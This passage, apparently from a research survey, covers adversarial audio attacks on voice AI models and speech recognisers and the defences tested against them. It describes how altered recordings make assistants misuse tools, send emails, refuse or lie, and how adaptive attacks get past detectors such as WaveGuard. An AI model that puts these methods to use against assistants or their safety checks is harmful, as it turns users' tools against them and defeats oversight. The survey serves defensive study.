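The widely quoted range of 79% to 96% comes from this table and runs from the lowest to the highest average over these three models, not all 13. Planting the finished tool call usually worked better than planting a sentence that announces it. Chen and colleagues suspect that heavy training to produce well-formed calls makes the models complete one very readily.

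Voxtral-Mini did better in the last row because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The formula gives 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59 for that model, so in nearly all the failures the model never made the call.

The attack succeeds less often in longer recordings unless the attacker alters more of the audio. The researchers altered a 15-second stretch of each clip to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, respond that it couldn't hear anything. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised it to 89%, so the length of a meeting recording isn't much protection.

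#### Three commercial services

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice models from Microsoft and Mistral. For each misbehaviour, they used 50 recordings that had already worked on their own copy of an open model. This selection is realistic because an attacker can also test recordings before sending them.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
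| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two services, the attackers had an open version of the same model. The third, Voxtral Small, has the same audio encoder as the open model used for the attack but a different and much larger language model. The attack still worked fairly often, though it rarely produced an exact web address. A shared audio encoder may therefore be enough for some transfer. In AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, lead author Meng Chen says that closed models such as OpenAI's are much harder to attack but often contain open components, which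 the team is now studying.

In all of these tests, the researchers sent files through the companies' programming interfaces and used tools they had defined themselves. The recordings didn't pass through a loudspeaker, a microphone or a finished product such as Alexa+ or Siri AI. Futurism's report opens with a scenario in which a YouTube video playing in the background takes over a smart speaker, which goes well beyond what Chen and colleagues tested. A voice note that the user uploads is much closer to their tests, though Eugene Bagdasarian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst points out in the IEEE Spectrum article that compression and other processing could damage the hidden signal. Chen mentions newer, unpublished experiments that injected such audio into a live voice chat, but gives no figures.

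The researchers reported the attack to both companies. Mistral didn't answer IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that they had tested the model directly, whereas real applications often surround it with other software. It also said it offers developers tools and guidance for protecting those applications. Microsoft described the experiment fairly, but its approach leaves protection to each developer, and it didn't specify in its statement which tools would have stopped these recordings.

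### Warnings, self-checks and detectors

Chen and colleagues tried several defences, most of them adapted from work on text. The simplest was to warn the model by adding a description of the attack to its prompt, with one harmless exchange and one hijacked exchange as examples. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points, even though the recordings had been made to attack the unprotected model, without the warning in mind.

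The model was also asked to check whether its reply matched the user's request. This self-check caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean recordings. It missed almost all the replies in which the model refused or said it couldn't hear, because such replies look like ordinary failures. It did better when the reply was openly malicious.

Two other defences disturb the recording and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. Adversarial examples are often fragile, so a large change is suspicious. The first defence hides some of the audio tokens. Given one altered and one clean recording chosen at random, it ranks the altered one as more suspicious 71% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With its threshold set so that both error rates are equal, it would miss 21% to 36% of attacks and flag the same share of clean recordings. The second uses the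 distortions from WaveGuard, a defence for speech recognition, and ranked the pair correctly less than 60% of the time. WaveGuard normally compares transcripts, which these models don't produce, so this result is weak evidence of how well it protects a speech recogniser.

#### Looking at attention

The best detector looks for the changes in attention that the attack relies on. It measures how much the model attends to the recording compared with the user's request, across all its layers, and a simple classifier separates normal patterns from altered ones. The detector caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

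The second figure depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained as many altered recordings as clean ones, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. If one in 1,000 recordings on a real service were altered, then out of 100,000 recordings the detector would catch 93 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 1,900 harmless recordings, so around 95% of its alarms would be false. A service could still use the alarm to ask the user for confirmation, but probably not to block recordings.

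An attacker who knows about the detector can also lower the attention floor κ. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. This was a mild test because the attacker adjusted only one number. An attacker who optimised the recording directly against the detector might avoid it more often.

#### Compression

Sadasivan and colleagues, who attacked Qwen2-Audio with short noises, had more success defending it by processing the sound. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, stopped almost all of their attacks. Noise reduction was much less dependable. At full strength, it stopped the noises from working after an iPhone had recorded them through the air, but the original files still worked 70% of the time. Weaker settings didn't help.

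The researchers warn that an attacker could prepare for such processing, as they did for small shifts in time. This does not establish whether the same approach would defeat EnCodec, or whether EnCodec would stop AudioHijack. An echo changes the sound more smoothly than noise does, so it may survive compression better.

#### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues built a defence against commands that someone speaks over the user. It splits the mixed sound into two tracks and blocks the request if the quieter track belongs to a different speaker and contains meaningful words. Across the 11 models, this lowered the average success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. Two defences based on instructions in the prompt did less well on the one model where the researchers compared them.

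The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests in noise from streets, buses, stations and parks, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. A family kitchen may sound more like the meeting room than the bus. The defence also relies on the attacker's voice being different from the user's, so a replayed or cloned recording of the user could get past it. It probably wouldn't detect AudioHijack, because an echo adds no second speaker.

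#### Learned prompts

A language model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. *AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, October 2026) proposed learning eight such lists directly, instead of deriving them from words, and inserting them between the recording and the question. The rest of the model stays the same.

To train the lists, the researchers saved the model's answers to questions about clean recordings. They then added noise, silenced parts of the recordings, or inserted misleading speech or text, and adjusted the eight lists until the model gave its original answers. For recordings that were completely silent or drowned out by noise, they trained it to say that it couldn't determine the answer.

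The table shows the share of correct answers on SAKURA, a set of multiple-choice questions about recordings. In the attacked versions, a synthetic voice in the recording says one of the wrong options.

| Model | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, written instruction | Attacked, AnchorPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65.9% | 29.5% | 26.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.0% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 73.6% |
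| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68.2% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 52.1% |

The written instruction to rely on the audible evidence made almost no difference. A warning also failed in the AudioHijack tests. AnchorPrompt helped a lot and lowered accuracy on clean recordings by at most 1.2 points across three sets of questions, but the inserted voice still changed between 21% and 32% of the answers.

It is too early to count AnchorPrompt as a defence against hijacking. In the test, the inserted voice was audible and named a wrong answer but didn't order the model to do anything, and the training had included attacks of the same kind. Mousavi and colleagues did find that the model's answers usually became more stable in echoing rooms, which the training hadn't included. But in AudioHijack, an attacker shapes the echoes to control the reply, and could reshape them with the eight lists in place.

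### Replies that don't end

Some audio-language models also speak their answers, producing sound tokens until they generate an end marker. The muting attack on Whisper triggered a similar marker immediately. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026) instead makes the marker unlikely by adding a quiet perturbation to the user's question.

If pₜ is the probability that the model stops at step t, given that it hasn't stopped before, the expected length of the reply is

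Σ (over all steps t) t · pₜ · (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₜ₋₁).

If the probability p of stopping were the same at every step, the expected length would be 1/p tokens. A model with a 0.5% chance of stopping at each step would produce 200 tokens on average, and one with a 0.1% chance would produce 1,000. The attack uses the gradient to push the expected length towards the maximum. It is also designed to preserve the question's meaning, and it leaves silent parts of the recording unchanged because noise is easier to hear there.

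Cheng and colleagues tested three open models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. An attack succeeded if the reply reached the limit.

| Model | Average reply, clean | Average reply, attacked | Reached the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 tokens | 942 tokens | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 tokens | 920 tokens | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 187 tokens | 913 tokens | 83% |

Random noise never had this effect. The words of the reply stayed largely the same and the extra tokens were mostly silence, so a user would hear roughly the right answer with long pauses, while the server did more than four times the work. Peak memory use rose much less, by about 21% on LFM2.5-Audio and 8% on Fun-Audio-Chat.

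The title overstates what the experiment can show, because the replies did stop at the limit. An operator can also set such a limit, or cut off a reply after a few seconds of silence. The attacker also needs the model's parameters, since perturbations made for one model worked on another in only 7% to 13% of cases. MP3 compression weakened the perturbations too. For now, the attack looks more like a way to raise a company's computing bill than to shut down its assistant.

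### Does a separate transcript help?

A developer can still put speech recognition in front of the language model, as in the old chain. The model then receives text instead of the altered sound that AudioHijack uses to control its reply. To work, the same recording would have to make the recogniser write something harmful, which it wasn't designed to do. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but their recordings would probably fail.

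An attacker can instead target the recogniser, as GhostPrefix does by inserting a phrase before the user's own words. Keeping the recogniser private doesn't necessarily prevent such attacks. Many companies train a public model further on their own data, and *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that perturbations made for the public model work almost as well on the private version as those made with access to its parameters.

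Some altered sounds disrupt both designs. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes an attack on the step that turns sound into tokens. In one example, the altered sound also made the large Whisper model transcribe a ten-word sentence about a walk in the park as a rambling passage about the Olympics, with a word error rate of 250%. Random noise changed just one word. Planting a chosen command would be much harder than causing a wrong transcript like this one.

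Transcribing speech doesn't protect against malicious instructions spoken in ordinary words. If a guest in a recorded meeting says that the assistant should email the notes to a certain address, a good recogniser transcribes this correctly. The language model then has to determine whether the sentence is an instruction or part of the meeting, with even less information than the audio would provide, because a simple transcript doesn't record who was speaking.

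A model that receives the sound directly could in principle use the voice to tell the owner from a guest, but current models may not make much use of this. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared audio-language models with pipelines that transcribe the speech and give the text to the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The models retained information about how someone was speaking but failed to use it. The pipelines did better in background noise.

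This doesn't make Ultravox as safe as a pipeline. AudioHijack made a version of Ultravox misuse tools in 86% to 100% of trials. A model can respond to normal speech as if it had transcribed it, yet respond to an altered recording in ways that no transcript would explain. The direct connection is less safe because it passes the language model thousands of numbers that an attacker can adjust, rather than the short string of words in a transcript.

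| Attack | With a separate transcript | With direct audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording altered to control the reply (AudioHijack) | Probably fails | Worked on most open models tested |
| Sound altered to insert words into the transcript (GhostPrefix) | Worked on 13 open recognisers | Would need a new optimisation for the model |
| Command spoken in the recording or over the user | Passes through as text if the recogniser understands it | Often works, especially in a foreign language |
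| Instructions in an email or notification | No protection | No protection |

The attack in the last row doesn't involve sound. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026) reports that the security company SafeBreach used notifications to make Gemini take actions the user hadn't knowingly approved, and that Google mitigated the flaw in November 2025.

Another advantage of a transcript is that software can inspect it before the assistant acts. The software could search the text for commands, or compare it with what a direct-audio model is about to do. If the model is about to send an email that neither the user's request nor the transcript mentions, something is wrong. This comparison might catch many AudioHijack recordings, since their instructions don't exist as audible words. It wouldn't catch the meeting guest's instruction, which appears in the transcript.

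## Which defences protect speech recognition, and which have been broken?

An assistant can check a separate transcript before it acts, but the check depends on the transcript being accurate. Researchers have tried to protect speech recognition by detecting altered recordings, by cleaning them, and by making the model itself more resistant to attack. Many detectors catch more than 90% of the attacks their designers tried, but several of these stopped working once an attacker took them into account. The defences that have best withstood attacks force the attacker to add so much noise that people can hear it, though they don't stop every attack.

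### An attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Defences should be judged by how well they resist such attacks, because a company can't rely on keeping its defence secret. *Dompteur* (2021) points out that an attacker can build a surrogate for a hidden system and use it to prepare the attack.

Suppose a service rounds every number in a recording to the nearest multiple of 256 before transcribing it. Rounding removes many small changes, so it disrupts perturbations made without accounting for it. Like a codebook of sound tokens, rounding also has no useful gradient, but an attacker can run the real rounding step and then calculate the gradient as if the step had left the sound unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but often accurate enough to show how to change the recording. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker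 averages the gradient over many random draws, much as over-the-air attacks average over many rooms.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested rounding, smoothing and a lower sampling rate as defences. These defences cut the success rate of 25 ready-made CommanderSong clips on Kaldi from 100% to between 4% and 8%. Adaptive attacks on DeepSpeech got past the same three defences in 90% to 100% of attempts.

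*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a series of published defences, nearly all of them for images. It treats tests with attackers who don't know about the defence as a sanity check at most, because such attackers aren't hard to stop. One defended image classifier kept 63% accuracy against an attacker of this kind and about 57% in its designers' own adaptive test. A better adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same classifier without the defence.

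The re-tests also suggest how to spot a weak evaluation. An adaptive attack should do much better than one unaware of the defence, so similar results are suspicious. An attack with no limit on the noise it adds should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original audio, so one that fails probably has a bug.

### Changing the recording and comparing transcripts

Adversarial examples are often fragile, while honest speech usually survives a little compression or noise. A detector can therefore transcribe a recording x, apply some harmless change g, and transcribe it again. It raises an alarm if

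distance(f(x), f(g(x))) > t,

where the distance might be the share of letters that differ, and t is a threshold.

Some of the first tests used a small network that only tells ten spoken words apart. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tested six ways of changing a recording, including compression, filtering and shifting the sound between stereo channels. MP3 compression detected 71% of adversarial recordings, and Speex, a format made for internet calls, detected 88.5%. Flagging a recording whenever at least two of the six changes altered the network's answer detected 91.2%.

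Noise flooding detects altered recordings by measuring how much random noise it takes to change the speech recogniser's output. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, added noise in growing steps until the network output a different word. Altered recordings generally needed less noise than unaltered ones. Combining the results for five frequency ranges caught 93.5% of 856 altered recordings, and 91.8% of the recordings flagged were in fact altered. That implies about 71 false alarms on 900 unaltered recordings, or 8%, which is a high rate for a voice assistant.

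All these recordings came from one attack, which was designed without knowledge of the detectors. Rajaratnam and Kalita acknowledge that their result doesn't establish security against a more complex attack.

#### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to full speech recognition and did run an adaptive attack. It compared five changes to the audio. Filtering, rounding and lowering the sampling rate are simple, while the other two rebuild the speech from a rough description of it. The mel method keeps only the strength of the sound in frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear them, then makes a new recording from these strengths. Linear predictive coding describes how a vocal tract would shape each short slice of sound, then produces speech from that description.

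Each of the five changes classified at least 95% of recordings correctly on the targeted attacks by Carlini and Wagner and by Qin and colleagues. An untargeted universal perturbation was harder to detect, with 83% to 92% of recordings classified correctly, because it damages the original transcript instead of replacing it with a very different sentence.

An attacker who knows about the detector needs both transcripts to say the same thing. Hussain and colleagues therefore minimised

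c · ‖d‖² + loss(x + d, t) + loss(g(x + d), t),

where t is now the target sentence. They ran this attack on DeepSpeech. In the table, 50% is what guessing would give, and the last column compares the perturbation's peak with the recording's peak.

| Change | Correct on Carlini and Wagner's attack | Correct on adaptive attack | Peak of adaptive perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.5% |
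| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | 3.4% |
| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| Mel | 100% | 95.5% | 3.4% |
| Mel, louder attack | 100% | 50% | 18% |

The attacker needed almost no extra perturbation to get past filtering. To get past the mel method, the attacker needed a perturbation about 30 times larger than for the undefended model. People would certainly hear it in a quiet recording, but it would be less obvious in a loud song or over a bad phone line.

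These figures come from one attack, and a better one might need smaller perturbations. When Yang and colleagues attacked rounding, their perturbations peaked at roughly 30% of the recording. Hussain and colleagues got past a coarser form of rounding with perturbations that peaked at 1.5%, even though they had to fool both transcripts. The mel figure could fall in the same way.

The detector has to transcribe every request twice, but the two transcriptions can run in parallel. The mel step took 0.57 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech.

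### Comparing the start of a clip with the whole

Speech recognition uses context, so a perturbation made for a whole recording may not work on part of it. Yang and colleagues based a detector on this property, which they called temporal dependency. The detector transcribes the first half of a recording alone and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript.

One detector checks whether the transcript of a recording's first half matches the start of the full transcript. For an unaltered recording of "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half alone was transcribed as "then good bye said the raps". For a recording altered to make DeepSpeech write "this is an adversarial example", the first half alone was transcribed as "thes on adequate". Given one altered and one unaltered recording, the detector ranked the altered one as more suspicious about 93% of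 the time.

Yang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. Altering only the first half of the recording almost never worked, and neither did altering the halves separately and joining them. A third attack optimised the whole recording and its first half together. If the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording, this attack reduced the detector's ranking score to between 52% and 64%, close to guessing. Cutting at a random point improved detection again, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks.

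*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* overturned this conclusion. The original attack had sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise, which suggested a fault in the attack. The new version used nearly the same formula, but optimised for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once, so that each part would be transcribed as the beginning of the target sentence. Every attempt produced the target and fooled the detector, even when the cut was made at a random point. The largest change to any number in the recording rose from a median of 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

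With the defence in place, the attacker needed about 12% more noise. The idea behind the original adaptive test was sound, but the attack apparently didn't run well enough to find the solutions. Defenders who test their own work have little reason to keep looking for this kind of fault in the attack.

### Asking several recognisers

A detector can also send the recording to different speech recognition systems and check whether they agree. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) protected one version of DeepSpeech by comparing its transcripts with those from a slightly newer version and from Google's and Amazon's services. In one case, the protected model transcribed "I wish you wouldn't" as "A sight for sore eyes", while both commercial services transcribed it correctly.

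The detector converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that "write" and "right" don't count as a disagreement. It then measures how similar the transcripts are and passes the scores to a small classifier. On 2,400 unaltered and 2,400 altered recordings, it was correct 99.88% of the time, with false alarms on 0.04% of the unaltered ones. With the newer DeepSpeech as the only second recogniser, it was correct 99.6% of the time. But the second recogniser has to be accurate. With Kaldi, the detector's accuracy was below 80%, because Kaldi made too many mistakes on unaltered speech.

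The detector works as long as an attack on one recogniser fails on the others. Zeng and colleagues expected that attacks would one day fool several recognisers at once, and trained a version of the detector to catch them. They had no recordings of such attacks, so they made up similarity scores for them, always assuming that at least one recogniser would get the words right.

A detector that compares transcripts from several speech recognition systems can miss an attack if the other systems also transcribe the hidden command. An earlier survey had found that targeted attacks almost always fail to transfer between systems. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) responds with attacks that did transfer, for example from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's service, and argues that transfer is difficult mainly when the target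 phrase is only weakly present in the sound. By 2024, attack songs optimised on four open models worked on both Siri and Alexa.

Commands that sound like noise may be an even simpler way to evade this detector. They contain the real command, so different recognisers may well transcribe them identically. Zeng and colleagues tested neither these commands nor an attack optimised against all of their recognisers together.

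### The base rate

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, as with the attention detector for audio-language models. The imbalance could be far greater on a busy voice assistant. If a service received ten million legitimate requests and ten attacks a day, a detector that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate requests would raise 100,000 false alarms a day and ten true ones.

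False alarms: 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

Share of alarms that are real: 10 / (10 + 100,000) ≈ 0.01%

If the assistant refuses every flagged request, it rejects 10,000 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. For half the flagged requests to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in a million. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a developer would need to test about three million legitimate recordings without a false alarm.

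No study described here comes close to that. Hussain and colleagues used 100 recordings that contained no attack. Zeng and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, or one false alarm in 2,400 recordings. That rate would mean about 4,000 false alarms a day here, and with only one case the true rate could easily be several times higher. Most test recordings were also of people reading aloud, while real requests include children's voices, accents and television noise. Hussain and colleagues do note that such a service needs an extremely low false-alarm rate.

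The detector would raise fewer false alarms if it checked only a few kinds of request, such as those that unlock a door or send money. If these made up one request in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 100 a day, and the assistant could ask those users to confirm.

### Removing what people can't hear

A service can also clean every recording instead of trying to detect the suspicious ones. The simplest method is a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) finds that this could be an effective defence against an attack that suppresses part of Whisper's transcript, but a low-pass filter did little against the feature-vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*.

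An attacker who knows which frequencies the filter removes can use the others. *Dompteur* tested this with versions of Kaldi limited to part of the frequency range. The attack still worked on 11 of 20 recordings when only 300 to 3,000 hertz was kept, roughly the range of an old telephone. The attack worked on all 20 when 500 to 7,000 hertz was kept.

#### Dompteur

Dompteur filters sound inside the range of speech as well as outside it. It calculates the masking threshold for each slice of sound and deletes the inaudible sound below it, which is where the attack by Schönherr and colleagues hides its perturbation. Developers can also raise the threshold by a few decibels to delete some faintly audible sound.

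The defence then trains Kaldi from scratch on filtered speech, because ordinary Kaldi relies on sounds that people can't hear. Ordinary Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when it received filtered speech, while the retrained model's was 6.1%.

The unmodified attack by Schönherr and colleagues produced no successful examples against Dompteur, but an adaptive version that calculated its gradient through the filter did. The table shows the adaptive attack's results on 50 speech recordings, counting the least noisy success for each. A negative signal-to-noise ratio means that the perturbation has more energy than the speech.

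| Threshold raised by | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Dompteur, no hiding | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Deleting only inaudible sound hardly slowed the attacker. The protection comes from stricter settings, which also remove audible sound. The strictest raised the word error rate on normal speech to 7.8%, about a third more mistakes than ordinary Kaldi makes. The paper's headline figure, that the defence adds 21 to 24 decibels of noise, comes from the 12-decibel setting, where only two attacks succeeded.

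In a listening test with 355 people, the perturbations were clearly audible. But the defence gives less protection when the attacker starts from music. At the 6-decibel setting, 45 of 50 attacks on music worked, and the perturbation had about a fortieth of the music's energy. At 12 decibels, 3 of 50 worked, and the music still had more energy than the perturbation. Since attackers like to hide commands in songs, the results for music may be more relevant.

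The study attacked Kaldi with audio files, using one short target sentence. The researchers expect attacks played over the air to need more noise. Dompteur can do little against commands meant to sound like noise, because they are already audible.

#### Cleaning with a generative model

One defence is to rebuild the whole recording with a generative model. Yang and colleagues tried an early form of this, an autoencoder, which compresses speech and then reconstructs it. On Common Voice, it raised the word error rate for unaltered speech from 27.5% to 57.6%, and the altered recordings still weren't transcribed properly.

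Diffusion-based purification cleans a recording with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn random noise into realistic speech by removing a little noise at a time. The service first adds enough noise to mask the adversarial perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. The perturbation should disappear too, while the words remain because they are much louder.

AudioPure works this way. On Whisper-small, it more than halved the word error rate under the best earlier attack but did little against the feature-vocoder attack. That attack changes the speech itself, so a purifier that models only how speech sounds may not distinguish the changes from ordinary variation. An attacker can also try to optimise through the purifier, averaging over its random noise, so a fair test of purification has to include this attack.

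### Training on attacks and on noise

Adversarial training shows the model attacked recordings together with the correct transcripts. In its usual form it solves

minimise the average over recordings of [ the largest loss(x + d, correct transcript) for any ‖d‖ < ε ].

The part in brackets is an attack. For every recording, the trainer first searches for the most damaging perturbation, then adjusts the model to transcribe the perturbed recording correctly. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly ten times as long.

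Training a speech recognition model on attacked recordings takes a lot of computation, which has limited the method's use, according to Olivier and Raj (2021) in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. One earlier project trained on a quick single-step attack, an approach they consider far less robust. Training on attacked recordings helped Whisper-small resist earlier attacks but barely helped against the feature-vocoder attack.

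Training on ordinary noise is much cheaper, and many developers do it anyway. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, asked whether it also helps against attackers. They trained four kinds of model on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with and without added background noise, echoes and changes of speed. Then they ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 300 recordings per model. Each cell shows the result without and with the noisy training:

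| Model | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, noisy | Attack success | Perturbation's peak below the recording's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.1% → 3.0% | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35 → 35 dB |
| Sequence model 1 | 8.2% → 8.6% | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88% → 74% | 27 → 24 dB |
| Sequence model 2 | 9.2% → 10.0% | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98% → 96% | 42 → 38 dB |
| Transformer | 9.9% → 8.5% | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56 → 55 dB |

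Pizzi and colleagues overstate the benefit of noisy training when they conclude that it improves robustness across the board. The first sequence model improved noticeably, but attacks on it still succeeded three times out of four. Attacks on the transformer first succeeded after about 20 steps, with or without the extra training. The models that improved most against attacks also improved most in ordinary noise, and wav2vec 2.0 had probably learned to handle noise before the experiment began.

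### Transcribing noisy copies and taking a vote

When the model is in use, randomized smoothing makes several copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, transcribes them all, and takes a vote over the transcripts. The attacker's perturbation is small compared with this noise, so the noisy copies of an altered recording closely resemble those of the original, and the vote should give a similar result.

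Voting across noisy copies of the input is simple for a classifier, which picks one label from a short list. It is harder for speech recognition, because a long sentence is rarely transcribed from noisy audio without a mistake. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript got more votes than any other.

They solved this with ROVER, an older method for combining the output of several recognisers, which lines up the transcripts and votes on each word. Five invented transcripts of the request about Alice show how it works:

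| Copy | Transcript |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | remind me to call alex at nine |
| 2 | remind me to call alice at five |
| 3 | remind me to fall alice at nine |
| 4 | remind me call alice at nine |
| 5 | remind be to call alice at nine |

Each of the five transcripts contains a different mistake, but in each position at least four have the right word, so the vote returns "remind me to call alice at nine".

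#### What it costs the attacker

Olivier and Raj tested the method on DeepSpeech 2 with 16 noisy copies per recording. They trained the model briefly on noisy speech, because otherwise it makes too many mistakes on the copies. Their attacks were adaptive and averaged the gradient over 16 noisy versions. The middle columns show word error rates under an untargeted attack, and the last column shows how loud a perturbation had to be to make the model output a sentence chosen by the attacker.

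| Version | Clean | Attack at 35 dB | Attack at 30 dB | Signal-to-noise ratio of targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 8% | 63% | 89% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 16 dB |
| Noisy training only | 13% | 46% | 63% | 15 dB |
| Smoothing, weaker noise | 9% | 31% | 43% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing, stronger noise | 14% | 34% | 46% | 8 dB |

With the stronger noise, planting a sentence took a perturbation with about 80 times as much energy as before. That perturbation is only 8 decibels quieter than the speech, with a sixth of its energy, so listeners would notice it. The stronger noise is therefore good protection against hidden commands.

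This defence protects much less well against transcription errors. Olivier and Raj describe their best model as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise, but at 35 decibels it still got about a third of the words wrong, or about two words in a seven-word request.

Noisy training on its own did better in Olivier and Raj's tests than in those by Pizzi and colleagues, raising the attacker's noise by 12 decibels. The two studies used different models and different noise, and it is unclear which difference matters. Olivier and Raj trained on the same kind of random hiss that they added later, while Pizzi and colleagues used a mixture of everyday sounds.

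A service that can't retrain its model can clean the noisy copies with a standard noise filter instead. With the weaker noise, filtering gave a word error rate of 14% on the full set of clean test recordings, compared with 9% for the retrained model. Both methods need 16 transcriptions per request, though a graphics card can usually process them together.

#### Why the guarantee is weaker for sentences

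For a classifier, smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise on each number has a typical size σ, and the winning label appears in a share p of noisy copies, then no perturbation smaller than

R = σ · z(p)

can change the winner. Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left, so it is 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%.

Olivier and Raj apply this result by reducing transcription to a yes-or-no question. They pick a sentence s and check whether the word error rate between it and a noisy copy's transcript is below a limit k. If a share p of the noisy copies passes, more than half will still pass under any perturbation smaller than R.

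This guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee of the correct transcript. With k at 20%, "remind me to call Alice at five" counts as close to "remind me to call Alice at nine", because only one word in seven differs. A limit low enough to exclude that error would also require the recogniser to transcribe the whole request correctly in most of the noisy copies, which is unlikely with so much noise.

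The guarantee also covers only very small perturbations. In a two-second request of 32,000 numbers, the added noise has a total size of about √32,000 · σ, or 179σ. If 84% of copies pass, R equals σ, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to a level 45 decibels below the noise. The noise in these tests was roughly 7 to 14 decibels below the speech. The guarantee would therefore cover only perturbations more than 50 decibels below the speech, while the targeted attack on the undefended model needed a perturbation 27 decibels below it.

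Finally, the service has to estimate p. A useful estimate takes tens of thousands of transcriptions of a single sentence, more than Olivier and Raj could run. The evidence for smoothing is therefore the measured results, which a better attack could still weaken.

### The defences compared

The table lists the strongest result for each defence beside the strongest result against it. If none of these studies tested a defence against an adaptive attack, its high detection rate is only preliminary evidence that it works.

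| Defence | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Cost on honest speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise flooding | Caught 93.5% of one known attack on single words | No adaptive test | About 8% false alarms |
| WaveGuard with filtering, rounding or a lower sampling rate | At least 95% correct on known targeted attacks | No better than guessing against quiet adaptive attacks | A second transcription |
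| WaveGuard with the mel method | 95.5% correct on an adaptive attack at 3.4% of the recording's peak | No better than guessing at 18% | A second transcription and a slower change to the sound |
| Temporal dependency | Ranked altered recordings correctly about 93% of the time | Adaptive attack always succeeded with about 12% more noise | A partial second transcription |
| Several recognisers | 99.88% correct on known attacks | Some attacks transfer; no adaptive test on real audio | One false alarm in 2,400, and every request goes to several systems |
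| Dompteur | No successful attack on 50 speech recordings at the strictest setting | All 50 succeeded at the mildest; music hides more | Word error rate up from 5.9% to 7.8% at the strictest setting |
| Diffusion purification (AudioPure) | Word error rate under the best earlier attack cut from 99.5% to 42.4% | 70.9% under the feature-vocoder attack | A generative model processes every request |
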